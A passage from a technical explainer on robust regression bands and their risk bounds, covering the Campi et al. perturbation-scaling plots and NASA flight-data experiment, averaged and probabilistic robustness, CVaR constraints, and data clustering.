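The radius of A is rarely certain, so it helps to know how the risk changes when the errors are larger or smaller than expected. Campi and colleagues keep the trained band fixed, multiply every perturbation in A by a factor q, and plot the risk bound against q. The plot shows the bound on the ordinary risk at q = 0 and the bound for A itself at q = 1.

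The plot needs no further training, because the clearances already give the largest factor q at which each region still fits inside the band. The adversarial complexity at a given q is the number of data points whose largest factor is below q, plus any other points with a chosen perturbation on the edge of the band or outside it.

In the earlier linear band with slope 1, half-width 0.5 and discs of radius 0.1, data points with residuals of 0.300, 0.350, 0.355 and 0.380 have largest factors of 1.41, 1.06, 1.03 and 0.85. One of the four discs leaves the band at q = 1, but three do at q = 1.1. If many data points behaved like this, the bound would jump just beyond q = 1, and it would be unwise to rely on the band if the radius were known only to within 10 percent.

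In the synthetic example, the plots for the two bands with ρ = 0.05 cross. The ordinary band has the smaller bound with no attack (0.099 against 0.11), and the robust band has the smaller bound at full strength (0.13 against 0.22). Judging by these bounds, robust training helps only if the attack is strong enough. The robust band has no lower bound for q below 1, because some of its chosen points then lie outside the shrunken discs. The paper's caption attributes the missing lower bound to the ordinary band, but that band's only chosen point is the centre, which is always inside the discs.

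Each value of q is another candidate that the joint confidence level must cover, but a coarse grid is enough. The adversarial risk can't fall as q grows, so a bound computed at one value also holds for all smaller ones. With 20 values, the bound at complexity 7 rises only from 0.055 to 0.063.

### The flight data

The second experiment uses measurements from a NASA study of aircraft that lose control in flight. Researchers at the Langley centre flew a remotely piloted, 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner into a stall and recorded its lift coefficient. The band predicts this coefficient from the angle of attack and the sideslip angle. The flights were nominally identical, but the measurements varied considerably between them.

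Campi and colleagues trained on 1,350 measurements from 12 flights and kept two test sets of 5,000 measurements each, one from the same 12 flights and one from four others. They treat a new flight as a perturbation of the old ones. Studies of the differences between flights suggested an ellipsoid for A. Its half-axes are 0.2 for the angle of attack and 0.02 for the lift coefficient, and the half-axis for the sideslip angle grows with that angle. The finite set has 15 points on the ellipsoid's surface, which gives 20,250 constraints. The penalty ρ is large enough to leave no training point outside.

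| | Ordinary training | 15 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Adversarial risk | 0.048 to 0.120 | 0.002 to 0.029 |
| Errors on the same 12 flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
| Errors on the four new flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
| Four times the rate on new flights | 7.7% | 1.4% |

The half-width grows by 18 percent and the upper bound falls by a factor of about four. The two risk intervals don't overlap, so the robust band has a lower adversarial risk with confidence of at least 99.98 percent. We can't conclude this for the synthetic data, where the intervals for ordinary and robust training overlap at both values of ρ. The 15 points also worked well, since all 14 data points counted in the robust band's complexity have a chosen perturbation on the edge, and no other region leaves the band.

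The test on the same 12 flights supports the bounds on the ordinary risk, since both error rates fall within them. The bounds are 0.0027 to 0.0317 for the ordinary band and at most 0.0293 for the robust one. The check of the adversarial bounds, in the last row of the table, is much weaker.

#### Multiplying the error rate by four

The adversarial risk concerns whole regions, but a test set contains single measurements. Campi and colleagues imagine grouping four measurements, one from each new flight, as four draws from the same region. A group would fail if any member fell outside. They found no practical way to form the groups, so they multiplied the error rate by four. They acknowledge that this counts some groups more than once and that four draws can miss a region's worst point, and they hope the two errors roughly cancel.

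There is no reason to expect this agreement. For the ordinary band, the chance that a group of four fails can range from 1.92 percent, if its members always fail together, to 7.7 percent, if no two ever do. The chance that the full region fails could be higher. The factor of four is the number of flights held back for testing. With two flights, the estimate for the ordinary band would be 3.8 percent, below the interval, and with eight it would be 15 percent, above it. Any factor from three to six puts both bands inside their intervals, so the agreement is weak evidence.

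The adversarial risk could have been estimated directly from the 5,000 test measurements, which come from the same flights and are fresh draws from the training distribution. This would mean placing the ellipsoid around each measurement and counting how many ellipsoids extend outside the band, using the same containment test as in training. The paper describes this method, but only for validating bounds on synthetic data.

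The new flights can also be used to test whether A is large enough. If every new measurement were an old one perturbed within A, the error rate on new flights could not exceed the adversarial risk. The observed rates of 1.92 and 0.34 percent are well below the upper bounds of 12.0 and 2.9 percent, so they don't suggest that A is too small. Campi and colleagues don't state which flights they used to size the ellipsoid. If they included the four test flights, even this comparison would be partly circular.

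### Limits of the two experiments

Both experiments come from the paper that proposes the method, and neither perturbs more than three coordinates. Five points around a disc and 15 on an ellipsoid work well in two and three dimensions, but sets of similar size protect far less of the region when ten coordinates are perturbed. Neither experiment measures how much this would worsen the width or the risk.

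Each experiment also uses only one training sample. The complexities of 3, 4 and 7 in the synthetic example could easily change order with another draw of 500 points. Because the data are synthetic, the paper could have estimated each band's true adversarial risk on thousands of fresh points, but it gives only the bounds. It also reports no solve times, so readers can't use it to choose between a larger Â and the cutting-plane algorithm. It tests only one inflation factor, 3/2, and only at ρ = 4.

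### Averaging over the perturbations

If the extra width is unacceptable, one can settle for partial protection. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (Bertsimas and Ma, 2024) proposes minimizing the average squared error over the region instead of the largest. For a region that is symmetric around zero, this amounts to ridge regression, as training with random noise does, because positive and negative changes cancel except in the squared term. If every input reading can move by up to r, the average squared change is r²/3, so N data points give a penalty of (Nr²/3)‖w‖².

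In the instrument example, with a residual of 1, a slope of 1.5 and errors up to 0.3, the average squared error is 1.07 and the worst is 2.10, so averaging barely penalizes the slope. The average absolute residual is 1, and a band with that half-width would fail for half of all possible errors.

Bertsimas and Ma show that the match with ridge regression no longer holds when the region is lopsided, because the average perturbation is not zero. A sensor that tends to drift upward shifts the average residual, so the fit has to correct for that shift as well as penalize the weights.

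The published penalty for an ellipsoidal region appears to contain an error. With d inputs and a limit of r² on the sum of all squared changes, a direct calculation gives Nr²/(Nd + 2), or about r²/d. The published value is 1/d, which is about 11 times too large at r = 0.3, the largest radius tested.

On ten standard regression data sets, averaging had a test error 0.4 to 0.9 percent lower than worst-case training. In synthetic tests, the advantage shrank as the number of data points or informative inputs grew. Random perturbations were added to the data before it was split into training and test sets, so the test measured average error, which is what averaging minimizes. The result reasonably supports averaging when errors are random and accuracy is the goal. It does not apply to worst-case error, which averaging does not minimize.

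### Protecting against most perturbations

A less drastic step is to require the band to hold for, say, 95 or 99 percent of each data point's perturbations. Robey develops this idea, called probabilistic robustness, for neural networks and reports that it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

The width this saves depends strongly on the number of perturbed coordinates. In the instrument example, with errors spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, protecting against 95 percent of them takes a half-width of 1.405 instead of 1.45, which is too small a saving to justify the effort. The saving is much larger for a ball in 100 dimensions, where few perturbations come close to the worst one. If they are spread evenly over the ball, 99 percent of them push a residual towards a given edge by less than 0.23r‖v‖, with v = (w, −1), while the worst pushes it by r‖v‖, so the allowance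 for perturbations falls by more than three quarters.

The requirement "at most 5 percent fall outside" isn't convex in the weights, so it is hard to train on directly. Wang, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Mean Robust Optimization*, describe the usual substitute, the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst 5 percent. If this average meets the limit, at least 95 percent of perturbations do too. With M random perturbations per data point and an allowed fraction α, the band's constraint becomes

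tᵢ + (1/(αM)) Σⱼ max(0, |yᵢ + εⱼ − f(uᵢ + δⱼ) − b| − tᵢ) − γ ≤ ξᵢ,

where tᵢ is one extra unknown per data point. This is convex, and a standard solver can handle it. In the instrument example, it leads to a half-width of about 1.43, between the 1.405 that 95 percent protection needs and the worst case of 1.45. Because the M perturbations are only a sample, the constraint controls the fraction within the sample, and the fraction over all of A can be somewhat higher.

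This gives up protection against an adversary who chooses the perturbation, because the adversary will pick from the remaining 5 percent. The method therefore suits instrument noise better than deliberate attacks. Neural networks may not need separate training for probabilistic robustness. *PRBench*, a benchmark of such training methods, notes that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a "free by-product" (*PRBench* (2025)). It also finds that hybrid methods, which aim for both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, take longer to train.

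### Clustering the data

Wang and colleagues reduce computing time rather than protection. They start from distributionally robust optimization, where the program grows with the number of data points. They group the data into clusters, replace each cluster with its centre, weighted by the cluster's share of the data, and let the centres move within a common budget. The result is the original program if each data point has its own cluster, and classical robust optimization around the mean of the data if there is only one cluster.

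If the constraint is linear in the uncertain quantity, one cluster is enough, because clustering changes nothing except possibly through limits on the values that quantity can take. If the constraint is concave, clustering makes the program more cautious. Without such limits, the increase is at most L/2 times the mean squared distance of the data from their cluster centres, where L bounds how fast the constraint's gradient can change.

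In a capital budgeting problem with 20 projects and 120 data points, two clusters performed almost as well as 120. The program shrank from 26,626 variables to 666 and ran about 100 times faster. The data came from two slightly different distributions, so it isn't surprising that two clusters were enough.

Clustering the data points can make the program for a band less cautious, because its constraints use the absolute residual, which is the larger of two linear functions. Suppose two data points have the same input and outputs of 1 and −1. Their centre has output 0, so a flat line through it has no error there but misses both data points by 1. Wang and colleagues compensate with a larger budget, which they tune by cross-validation. Clustering also weakens the risk bounds because removing any data point moves the centre of its cluster, so the trained band can depend on every point and the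 complexity can be as large as N.

Clustering makes more sense for the perturbations of a single data point. Suppose A consists of 10,000 recorded instrument errors and the model is curved. The user can group the errors into 20 clusters, use the centres as Â, and add a Lipschitz buffer to each constraint to cover the distance from the centre to the farthest error in its cluster. The band then holds for every recorded error of each training point, up to that point's slack, with 20 constraints per data point instead of 10,000. The drawback is the width of the buffer. The risk bounds remain valid if the error log is separate from the training data.
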